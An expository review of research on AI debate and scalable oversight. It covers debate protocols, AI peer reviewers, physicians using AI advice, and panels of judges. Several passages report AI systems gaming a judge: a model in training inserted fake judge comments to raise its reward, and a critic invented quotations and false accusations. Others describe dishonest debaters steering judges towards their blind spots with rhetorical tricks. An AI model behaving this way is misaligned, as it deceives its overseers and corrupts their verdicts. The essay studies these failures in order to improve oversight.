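*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed opposition between debaters. Two AI consultants start with different answers, one of them correct, and try to find the premise their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model then gives a verdict.

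On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this procedure and 49.2 per cent after a standard debate, which is about what they would achieve by choosing between the two answers at random. The procedure's advantage was clearest when the judge was much weaker than the consultants.

The result shows that weak judges can do better when consultants are not held to opposing sides, but much of the improvement may come from leaving the judge fewer cases to decide. Jiang and colleagues assume that a judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree. Her accuracy is then roughly the chance that both settle on the right answer, plus the chance that they still disagree multiplied by her chance of choosing correctly when they do. If they agree on the right answer 45 per cent of the time, agree on the wrong one 25 per cent of the time and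 disagree the remaining 30 per cent, a judge who understands nothing and tosses a coin whenever they disagree will be right 60 per cent of the time.

The procedure depends on consultants who want to find the truth, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that dishonest consultants would undermine a standard debate just as badly. But a debate gives the judge two cases to compare, whereas a false consensus may give her no reason to look further. If a reviewer's assistants are honest and capable, asking them to find the premise they disagree on could still be more useful than asking each to win.

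### Which help improved human fact-checking

Evidence from human judges also supports giving help that leaves the conclusion to the judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The correct answers came from trained raters. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

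The researchers compared ten groups, one of which worked without help, and focused on 280 sentences about which the AI system was least confident. The system's verdicts on these were right only 60.5 per cent of the time, less often than those of the unaided group. Raters in the debate group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, with no replies.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | Effect when the AI verdict was right | Effect when the AI verdict was wrong |
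|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | – | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | None | None |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | Helped | None |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Helped | Harmed |
| Debate | 64.9% | None | None |

("None" means no statistically significant effect.)

Only the selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). They raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the system's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the system was right, but misled people when it was wrong. People also relied too much on a verdict shown with a confidence score, even without the reasoning. This over-reliance persisted in a separate test that offered a bonus for accurate ratings.

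Raters did not over-rely on the debate, but it did not help them either, and they were significantly less accurate with it than with the quotations. They may have ignored it. The debate was twice as long as the next longest form of help, and nobody had trained the AI system to argue for both sides. The two sides also did not reply to each other, so the experiment is a poor test of a well-run debate. Still, the results resemble those of the earlier story experiments, in which quotations helped judges and additional arguments did not.

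Jain and colleagues then combined people and AI differently, accepting the AI verdict when the system was confident and using a majority vote of human raters, who could see the quotations, for the remaining 280 sentences. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI system alone and 89.3 per cent when the raters had no help. People improved on a system that was more accurate than they were overall because the researchers sent them the cases on which it was weakest. The exact gain needs confirmation because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, and some raters in the best-performing group had practised in earlier rounds.

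In a later round, after practice, unaided raters reached 74.1 per cent accuracy on the 280 sentences, and the quotations no longer helped them. Seeing everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 per cent (p = 0.004). This shows that help which improves a beginner's judgement can make the same person's judgement worse later, but it does not establish how a specialist would respond, because these raters were practised members of the public.

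### Opposition during training

An opponent may be more valuable when AI systems learn from the judge's verdicts. A model trained on a weak judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the rewards.

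The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using a smaller, fixed model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model received a reward r equal to the share of the judge's eight votes that favoured its solution. In the debate version, it also played a critic that received 1 − r, so the critic's reward was higher when more votes went against the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

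Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. The model learned tricks such as inserting fake comments from the judge. With a critic, these tricks did not appear, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6 per cent without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

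In preliminary tests, a critic that stayed fixed while the other model learned did no better than no critic. This suggests that the critic has to adapt as new ways of fooling the judge appear. An experiment on a single judgement cannot detect the benefit of adapting. Rebuttals again made no difference with the standard judge. But when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal kept its verdicts more reliable and improved the solutions.

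The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward favoured rejection, and by the end of training it rarely confirmed any. Some of its objections concerned trivial ambiguities in the wording. When the judge was weakened, the critic also invented quotations and made false accusations. In the illustrative model, training raised f, so such a critic could be a poor aid to a reviewer who needs a verdict on one paper.

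Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words because longer ones soon dominated the judge. They think that without these limits, training by debate would probably teach the critic to exploit the judge. The limits also prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. In a similar experiment that they cite, Wells and colleagues found that solutions became more accurate but the critic won with spurious objections.

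All the judges in the training experiment were AI models, and every problem had a definite final answer. Kenton and colleagues do not know whether the benefit extends to value judgements or other questions without a clear answer, and they cannot yet explain why debate kept the judge reliable. Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was also slow, even when the researchers used the correct answers to reward it. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately, so it could often identify the right verdict before it could convince the judge.

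## Evidence from reviewers, physicians and other specialists

None of the judges in the experiments described so far was a specialist like the biologist with the mouse paper. The following studies involve peer reviewers and physicians, but in none of them did a specialist read two debaters defending opposite answers and then give a verdict. Most test a critic without an opponent or an adviser without a critic, so they provide only indirect evidence of how the biologist would judge a debate.

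### Errors that reviewers miss

A reviewer most needs a critic when she would otherwise miss the flaw. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008) measured how many errors reviewers miss. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, a journal gave 607 reviewers three published reports of trials that had assigned patients to treatments at random, after researchers had removed the authors' names and deliberately added errors. Each report contained nine major and five minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one. On average, they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. Nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one error, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, which appears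 to describe the same experiment.

These reviewers had the whole report in front of them, as the biologist does. Training does not seem to help. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, who received workshops, self-study packages, mentoring or feedback from editors. Their reports were no better on average, although results varied widely between trials.

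In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California released a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, for which they gave the 2008 manuscripts to 15 language models. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 per cent of the errors, compared with 27 per cent for the human reviewers, according to Geekweek Interia, a Polish technology news site. Even the weakest model found more than half. (The reviewers' averages for major errors alone work out at 29 to 33 per cent, so the 27 per cent presumably includes the minor ones.)

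The models might have memorised the old papers, or discussions of them, during training, so the researchers planted the same kinds of error in 58 trials published in 2026. Most of these trials appeared after the models' training had ended, and the researchers gave the models no internet access. The best result on these trials was 99 per cent.

The comparison is still unfair to the reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found a flaw serious enough to justify rejection. A reviewer who recommends rejection because the randomisation was broken has done her job, but she scores only 7 per cent if that is the only one of 14 errors she mentions. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that a language model keeps searching after it finds such a flaw. The models can also draw on standards for clinical trials that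 researchers did not yet widely follow in 2008.

Gomenyuk (2026) reports in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans at Detecting Methodological Errors in Clinical Studies*, a Russian news article, that two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored each review against a fixed list of the planted errors. A smaller concern is that both graders come from the developer of the top-scoring model, though the fixed list leaves them little room for favouritism.

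A critic also has to avoid reporting flaws that aren't there. The models reported flaws in 14 to 29 per cent of manuscripts without planted errors. Some of these reports may have been justified, since published trials can contain real flaws. The flaw the models reported most often in unaltered papers, including some in leading medical journals, was that the conclusions went further than the results.

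Models did much worse in a broader test by Hamroun (2026), *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, which planted a single flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The four models tested each found between 17.0 and 60.5 per cent of the flaws. They also recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews of the original articles. One model did so for 17.5 per cent of the articles and another for all of them, so a reviewer who consults only one model may get a recommendation that depends more on the model than on the paper.

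Several differences between the studies could explain the gap in their results. They used different sets of models, and a single flaw may be easier to overlook than one of 14. Clinical trials also follow strict reporting rules, which make departures easier to spot. The biologist's paper on nerve cells in mice is probably more like Hamroun's mixed collection, so she should not count on a critic to find 96 per cent of its errors.

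Both experiments measure how well a critic finds flaws, but not whether a reviewer recognises a flaw once somebody has pointed it out.

### Scientists who rated individual criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues come closer to testing this second ability in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). They recruited 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, to assess reviews of 82 papers in their own subfields. The papers had appeared in *Nature* and related journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, which publish the original referees' reports. Three AI reviewers worked from the same early manuscripts as those referees. They could open the supplementary files and the researchers' code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites.

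The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. For each one, a scientist decided whether it was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it had at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. Reviewers' average scores were:

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
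|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

(A criticism passed all three tests only if it received the highest rating for significance.)

The AI reviewers made more mistaken criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones tended to be more important. Only GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the best human on the combined measure (p = 0.009). The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews contained nearly nine on average and one contained 72. This limit may have improved the AI average by keeping out minor points. The AI criticisms also followed a distinctive layout of claims, quotations and comments,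 so the scientists could probably tell which ones came from an AI.

The most revealing figures for debate are those on how often the scientists disagreed. Two of them independently rated 908 criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8 per cent of the time. This rate is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the criticisms were correct and two people who nearly always answered "correct" would agree almost as often. The published figures imply that both scientists accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected about 36, and they disagreed on about 129. When at least one scientist rejected a criticism, both did in only about a fifth of cases.

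Two statistics that adjust for chance agreement differ widely on the same data. Cohen's kappa, for which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is better suited to such lopsided ratings and was 0.82. Either way, specialists in the right subfield often disagreed about which criticisms were mistaken. Some of these disagreements may have been about clarity, since an unclear criticism also counted as incorrect.

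The 45 scientists also worked slowly, spending 469 hours on 109 sets of reviews, or more than four hours per set. Reviewers took about two hours to review an entire manuscript in the one trial of reviewer training that recorded review time. A referee who has to read a debate as well as a paper will probably check each criticism less thoroughly than the 45 scientists did.

The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for statistical and methodological rigour, such as noticing that observations were not independent, which is the flaw in the mouse paper. They also valued that the AI reviewers read code. One AI reviewer compared a paper's equations with the program that implemented them and found that readers could not tell which of two versions the researchers had used. The scientist assessing that criticism said that checking code this way would take too much time to do regularly.

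The most common complaint (54 comments) was that AI reviewers did not know a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The specialist replied that the collaboration keeps this information inside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and that nobody expects it in such a paper. Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers claiming that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its models, but the specialist cited the lines that described the correction.

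A lay judge might have upheld either objection. One specialist quickly dismissed the first because they knew the field, and the other quickly dismissed the second because they knew where to look. The AI critic contributed statistics and code, while the specialist contributed knowledge of the field's customs. The biologist needs roughly the same division of labour.

Even so, nobody defended the papers against the criticisms. Kim and colleagues have since released a reviewing service with a debate mode, in which a paper's authors can challenge a criticism and the AI system either defends it or concedes. However, there is no independent judge, and the authors have an interest in the outcome.

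### Whether a second critic would find something else

Kim and colleagues also examined how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same point. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from the other, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two matched. Its judgements had matched human labels on 92.7 per cent of 164 test pairs. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of the paper in about 3 per cent of pairs, compared with 5 per cent for a human and an AI reviewer and 21 per cent for two AI reviewers.

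An AI reviewer adds about as much variety as another human reviewer. One AI reviewer raised about 27 per cent of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human raised about 26 per cent. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human had made, and the scientists judged 82 per cent of these correct. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper as 83 per cent of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46 per cent of cases.

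Different AI models notice many of the same things when they review, so two copies of one model, the usual debaters in experiments, will probably also miss many of the same things. This is a concern for debate because a debater cannot expose a flaw it has overlooked, however strong its incentive to win.

Comparisons of whole reviews have given conflicting results. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat well-paid experts' reviews on every measure they could construct, even though journal editors and authors had judged those human reviews unusually good. They also cite two earlier studies. In one, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know who had written each review, preferred the AI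 reviews on five of seven criteria. These results help an editor decide whose reviews to commission, but they do not show whether a referee makes better decisions after reading one.

### Physicians with a single adviser

Medicine provides more direct evidence about decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how critical care physicians use advice that is often wrong. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and physicians must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. Their AI system estimated the risk of death for each combination of fluid and drugs. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the treating clinicians' choices, but this advantage seemed to disappear in complicated cases.

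The experiment included 228 American physicians and six complicated cases. Five sepsis experts had already agreed on a quality rating for every possible treatment. Each physician received one type of advice: the single treatment with the lowest predicted risk, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. One randomly chosen case came without advice, as a baseline.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
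|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three types of advice made physicians significantly better or worse than they were unaided. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077), and physicians did significantly better with it than when told which options to avoid (p = 0.002). This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to leave physicians more room to think for themselves.

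Physicians who received a poor recommendation often improved on it. They tended to choose a treatment one step away, such as one with slightly more or less fluid, and these nearby treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. But they did not catch every error. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 8.0 per cent when they had no advice, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

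Physicians who saw a single recommendation did more than 24 percentage points better than if they had always accepted it, unlike the lay participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment. But the adviser's recommendations were optimal 31.8 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for the physicians unaided. Specialists can therefore correct an adviser who knows less than they do about the case, but there is little reason here to expect them to correct one who knows more, which is the situation debate is meant for.

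Showing physicians options to consider is like a debate without the arguments, because they see rival answers and have to choose. Several physicians found this confusing, and one wrote that "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Debaters would give reasons, but a specialist with little time may have the same complaint if both sides sound equally sure. Showing physicians options to avoid is like criticism that rejects answers without proposing one, and 23 physicians in that group said they would rather be told what to do.

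In another preprint from 2026, *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes reports that 225 physicians read written cases about critically ill neurological patients, together with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent when the advice was not steered. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

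This condition is close to the dishonest consultant in debate experiments because somebody designed the advice to lead physicians to a particular harmful choice, whereas the sepsis advice was poor because a model made mistakes. The result suggests that a medical degree gives limited protection against such advice. The natural next step would be to give the same physicians a second adviser who argues against the harmful choice. If debate is useful to specialists, harmful decisions should fall well below 49 per cent, without a matching increase in rejections of good advice.

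### Explanations that argue against the alternatives

Physicians already compare rival answers when they make a diagnosis, so a debate might suit them. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight specialists in neurology and epilepsy assessed AI explanations of ten real cases. Each patient had briefly lost consciousness because of an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes. The symptoms have often stopped by the time a doctor sees the patient, and no single symptom is enough to identify the cause.

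The researchers turned a statistical model's diagnosis into three kinds of short argument. The first named the two features that most supported the diagnosis. The second described what would have had to be different for each of the two other diagnoses to be more likely. The third used features of the case to rule out those two diagnoses, as doctors do when they work through a list of possible causes.

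All three arguments defended the same diagnosis, although ruling out the alternatives resembles a critic's work. A debater assigned to a different diagnosis would have looked for the features that the model had played down. Liedeker and colleagues asked doctors to rate the explanations and say whether they would use them with a colleague, which cannot show whether the doctors' diagnoses became more accurate. The study is more useful as a guide to how a debate for physicians could be structured, with each argument limited to a couple of findings that they can look up in the patient's record.

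The study also discusses Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI", in which a system presents evidence for and against each possible decision and makes no recommendation. This is similar to debate, except that one system prepares both cases instead of two systems competing to win. Physicians would have no early AI verdict to defer to, but nobody would have a reason to search hard for weak points in either case.

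### Supervisors of AI research

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that "there is no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols, which include debate, in production. They acknowledge progress in limited research settings. Companies may use such methods without disclosing it, but then outsiders have no results to learn from.

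Bodkin and colleagues argue that supervisors will run out of time long before AI systems produce work that no expert could understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code grew while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Automated accounts received far fewer still. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who says that staff now have to ask one copy of a model to read what another has produced.

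On this account, the supervisors are more like the biologist than like a lay judge. They could understand most of the work if they had time to read it. A critic who points to one doubtful function would save them time, but a long debate over every change would add to the backlog. Debate would therefore have to be reserved for disputed or important decisions, or be short enough for a supervisor to settle by looking up one fact.

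Bodkin and colleagues recommend a different safeguard, the comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the researchers responsible to explain it without help from AI. The researchers must thoroughly understand its design and what the code does, and know the main findings well, but they do not have to explain the model's internal workings. If nobody on the team understands an important part, work that depends on it stops until somebody does. Repeated failures can lead a company to withdraw releases.

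In a debate, a supervisor can give the right verdict on a program while understanding only the disputed line. An auditor would fail her for that, because Bodkin and colleagues regard approval without understanding as meaningless. Debate makes sense when she cannot acquire the understanding in time, and an audit when she could but has stopped trying. Being questioned may also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them. One physician in the sepsis experiment spent longer on a patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

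### What a specialist brings to the judge's role

Specialists should be better than lay judges at checking an argument, because they know which page to open and can tell whether an objection matters in their field. They can also use part of an argument without accepting all of it, as the physicians did when they adjusted a poor recommendation. In the earlier model of a critic and a judge, these skills raise v, the judge's chance of ruling correctly on an objection. Kim and colleagues found that two specialists with plenty of time often disagreed about which criticisms were mistaken, which suggests that v stays well below 100 per cent even for such judges.

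Knowledge of a field can also make a good objection look like a bad one. The physicist was probably right that nobody expects CERN to publish its internal files with every paper. But if most papers in the biologist's field count cells as independent observations, she might wrongly dismiss the critic's point about the mice as another case of an AI system not knowing the field's customs. A newcomer who doesn't know the custom might find the critic's argument easier to accept.

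The invented debate about 200 cells from four mice shows how much a strong prior belief matters. The biologist's belief in the paper fell from 70 per cent (odds of 7 to 3) to 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), so the debate divided her odds by 21. If she had started at 95 per cent, the same evidence would have taken her to about 48 per cent. If she had started at 99 per cent, she would have ended at about 83 per cent and still recommended the flawed paper, despite following the same argument and checking the same page.

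A strong belief helps when it is correct. Suppose a misleading critic attacks a sound paper with an argument that divides the odds by five. A judge who was 50 per cent confident in the paper drops to about 17 per cent and rejects it, while one who was 95 per cent confident drops to about 79 per cent and accepts it. Whether strong beliefs improve a specialist's verdicts depends on how often her confident first impressions are right. These calculations hold only if she weighs the evidence fairly. If she rates arguments by whether she already agrees with them, an honest critic's point will move her even less.

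The physician studies give little sign that specialists are too stubborn to benefit from a debate. Unaided physicians' first impressions of complicated sepsis cases varied greatly, and they chose an average of nearly eight different treatments among them for each case. Both good and poor advice swayed physicians, and deliberately harmful advice swayed them far too much. However, physicians facing an unfamiliar case may differ from referees who have defended a method for 20 years, and the reviewer studies did not record what participants believed before reading the criticism.

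Using AI critics could also weaken the skills specialists need to judge well. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults. If referees stop looking for errors because a critic usually finds them, they may be less practised at it when the critic is wrong.

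The planted-error studies offer a practical way to test debate on specialists. Researchers could plant one flaw in half of a set of papers and ask referees in the field for a verdict before and after they receive help. Some referees would read a critic's objection, some would read a full debate, and the rest would get extra time with the paper. Researchers could check verdicts on the altered papers against the planted flaws, without needing specialists to agree on a difficult case. Verdicts on the unaltered papers would be harder to mark, because a critic might find a real flaw that the original referees had missed.

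## Panels of judges and the errors they share

Journals usually ask more than one referee to read a paper, so the biologist is seldom the only judge. If three referees read the same debate about the mouse paper and the editor follows the majority, one referee's mistake does no harm as long as the other two are right. How often the majority is right depends on how accurate each referee is and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

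### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three judges are each right with probability p and make mistakes independently. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³.

| Accuracy of each judge | Three independent judges | Seven independent judges | Any number of judges who always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
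| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 60% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 40% |

When independent judges are right more often than not, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches 100 per cent as their number grows, but it approaches zero if they are usually wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet published the first theorem of this kind in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*.

When many people share a false belief, they are often right less than 50 per cent of the time. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who began with a false general belief were right only 44.4 per cent of the time, even after a debate. If three such judges voted independently, the majority would be right about 42 per cent of the time.

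Most panels will face a mix of questions. Suppose a panel reviews 100 claims. On 70 of them, each judge has a 75 per cent chance of being right. The other 30 involve a common misconception, which lowers that chance to 25 per cent. Each judge is right 60 per cent of the time overall, and a majority of three is right about 64 per cent of the time. A very large panel would get nearly all of the 70 right and nearly all of the 30 wrong, so its accuracy would level off at about 70 per cent. A large majority on one of those 30 claims would not be evidence that the panel was right.

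Choosing referees with different training helps, but a simple majority vote can lose much of the benefit. Suppose two biologists each have a 30 per cent chance of seeing that the mouse paper should have counted animals instead of cells, while a statistician has a 95 per cent chance. If they vote independently, the majority is right about 49 per cent of the time. That is better than the 22 per cent for three biologists, but the editor would be right 95 per cent of the time by following the statistician alone. In practice, editors read the referees' reasons as well as their recommendations, so one good objection can outweigh two favourable reports.

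### Votes and discussions among people

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining human judgements on their ten scientific and technological topics.

| Procedure | What the percentages count | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | Groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | Individuals | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
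| Discussion between a person and two AI models | Individuals | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The improvements under both voting rules were statistically significant (p = .028), but no group actually voted. The researchers used people's existing answers from the simplest debate experiment and the discussion experiment to calculate what groups of those people would have decided. Because the results come from reanalyzing existing data, they do not independently confirm that debate helps.

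Each group also counts as a single case, however many people are in it. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups, of which 31 had the right majority before the debate and 45 afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence can help if confident judges are right more often. In a simple version, two judges who choose one answer with confidence ratings of 40 and 30 lose to a third who chooses the other with a rating of 90. Here, weighting raised the number of correct groups by only two, to 33 before the debate and 47 afterwards.

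The gain of nearly 20 percentage points makes voting look more useful than it was. On the published figures, individual judges in those two experiments were right about 47 per cent of the time before the debate and 61 per cent afterwards. Voting moved both figures further from 50 per cent, as expected from the arithmetic, so the groups gained more partly because they started lower. Final accuracy matters more to an editor. After the debate, the majority vote beat the average individual by less than two points and the weighted vote did so by about four.

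In the discussion experiment, two to four people read a debate, gave their own answers and then talked for three to ten minutes. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Each person then gave a final answer individually, and the group did not have to agree. Accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, equivalent to one fewer person being right. In the other version, each person exchanged short written messages with two AI models, one assigned to each statement. Accuracy improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

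A short conversation among lay people may add little because they have all read the same three rounds of debate and none of them knows the subject. A panel of biologists and a statistician has more to discuss, since the statistician could explain why the number of mice matters. Carro and colleagues did not test mixed panels like this, and they regard all their results on multiple judges as preliminary.

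### Uniform and diverse panels of models

Panels of AI judges are cheaper to assemble, and Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven. As in their tests of single models, they assigned each judge either the true or the false general belief. Each debate went to two panels, one with a majority of one for the true belief and one with a majority of one for the false belief. If the judges had simply followed their assigned beliefs, the panels would therefore have voted correctly half the time.

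Uniform panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. After a debate, their votes were only 53.8 per cent accurate with three judges and 56.3 per cent with seven, a difference that was not significant. The larger panels kept the same slim majorities, so this did not test the effect of adding independent judges.

Diverse panels used five models from three companies, with judges also assigned different ages, backgrounds and other personal characteristics. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge diverse panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (p = .006). In uniform panels of the same size, accuracy went from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The difference between the two changes was significant with seven judges but not with three.

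Conformity caused much of the trouble in the uniform panels. In panels of three, judges changed their answers in 25.1 per cent of cases when the debate left them in the minority, compared with 8.2 per cent when it left them in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, the minority judge gave in 53.8 per cent of the time, and group accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent (p = .022). The drop came from panels that began with a majority for the true belief.

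In the uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave way to the majority more often than judges with the wrong one, which made giving way more harmful. In uniform panels of seven, 16.5 per cent of minority judges assigned the true belief abandoned a correct answer, while 8.6 per cent of those assigned the false belief adopted one. In diverse panels of seven the pattern reversed, with figures of 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels. They also consider the possibility that a model follows an instruction to hold a belief more closely when the belief is false.

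It is hard to say what made the diverse panels better, because they differed in both their models and their assigned personalities, and they were more accurate even before the debate. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, though an editor might most naturally choose that combination.

A panel of models from several companies may also be less independent than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one statement follows from another. Their nine votes contained about as much information as two independent votes. The formula used earlier for the effective number of cells from the same mouse also applies to judges who share errors. Nine judges count as two if the correlation between them is about 0.44, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) is about 2.

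People can lose their independence if they consult the same adviser. Three referees who ask the same chatbot about a paper might all accept its mistake, much as Recchia and colleagues' participants tended to grow more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. An editor who sees the referees agree would have no way of knowing that they had all repeated the chatbot's mistake.

### Errors that a debater can exploit

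These calculations treat the judges' mistakes as fixed, but a debater who learns what misleads judges can cause more of them. If the judges all have the same weakness, one speech can mislead the whole panel. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their story debates and found that the dishonest debater had appealed to the judge's false intuition in 29 per cent of them.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how rhetorical devices affect judges. Each of 369 people read one AI debate about a detective story, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use a rhetorical device: an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view, a logical fallacy, needless jargon or extra length. They did this equally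 often for the honest and dishonest sides.

On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four devices had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant by itself. Only 30 per cent of judges correctly identified the manipulated side. Of those who did, 48 per cent chose that side, compared with 63 per cent of the rest.

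A panel can magnify a shift of this size. Suppose three independent judges would each be right 55 per cent of the time, but the dishonest debater's rhetoric lowers that to 46.4 per cent. The accuracy of their majority vote then falls from 57.5 to 44.6 per cent, a loss of about 13 points, compared with 8.6 for a single judge.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. But training could also select for persuasive tricks, so their method reasonably imitates a debater that has learned to win. They also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This evidence is weaker, because there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. The two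 stories in which the honest side spoke first may have been easier.

### Juries as a partial remedy

UK AISI lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate. Konstantinos Voudouris, the cognitive scientist on its alignment team, argued in a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

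A judge's errors are a particular danger in debates that narrow a large dispute to one small question. Suppose a judge answers 99 per cent of such questions correctly. If the final questions were chosen at random, she would seldom cause a wrong verdict. But the debaters influence which question she answers. Her high average accuracy therefore provides limited protection against a dishonest debater who knows her weaknesses, because he may be able to lead her to the 1 per cent that she gets wrong.

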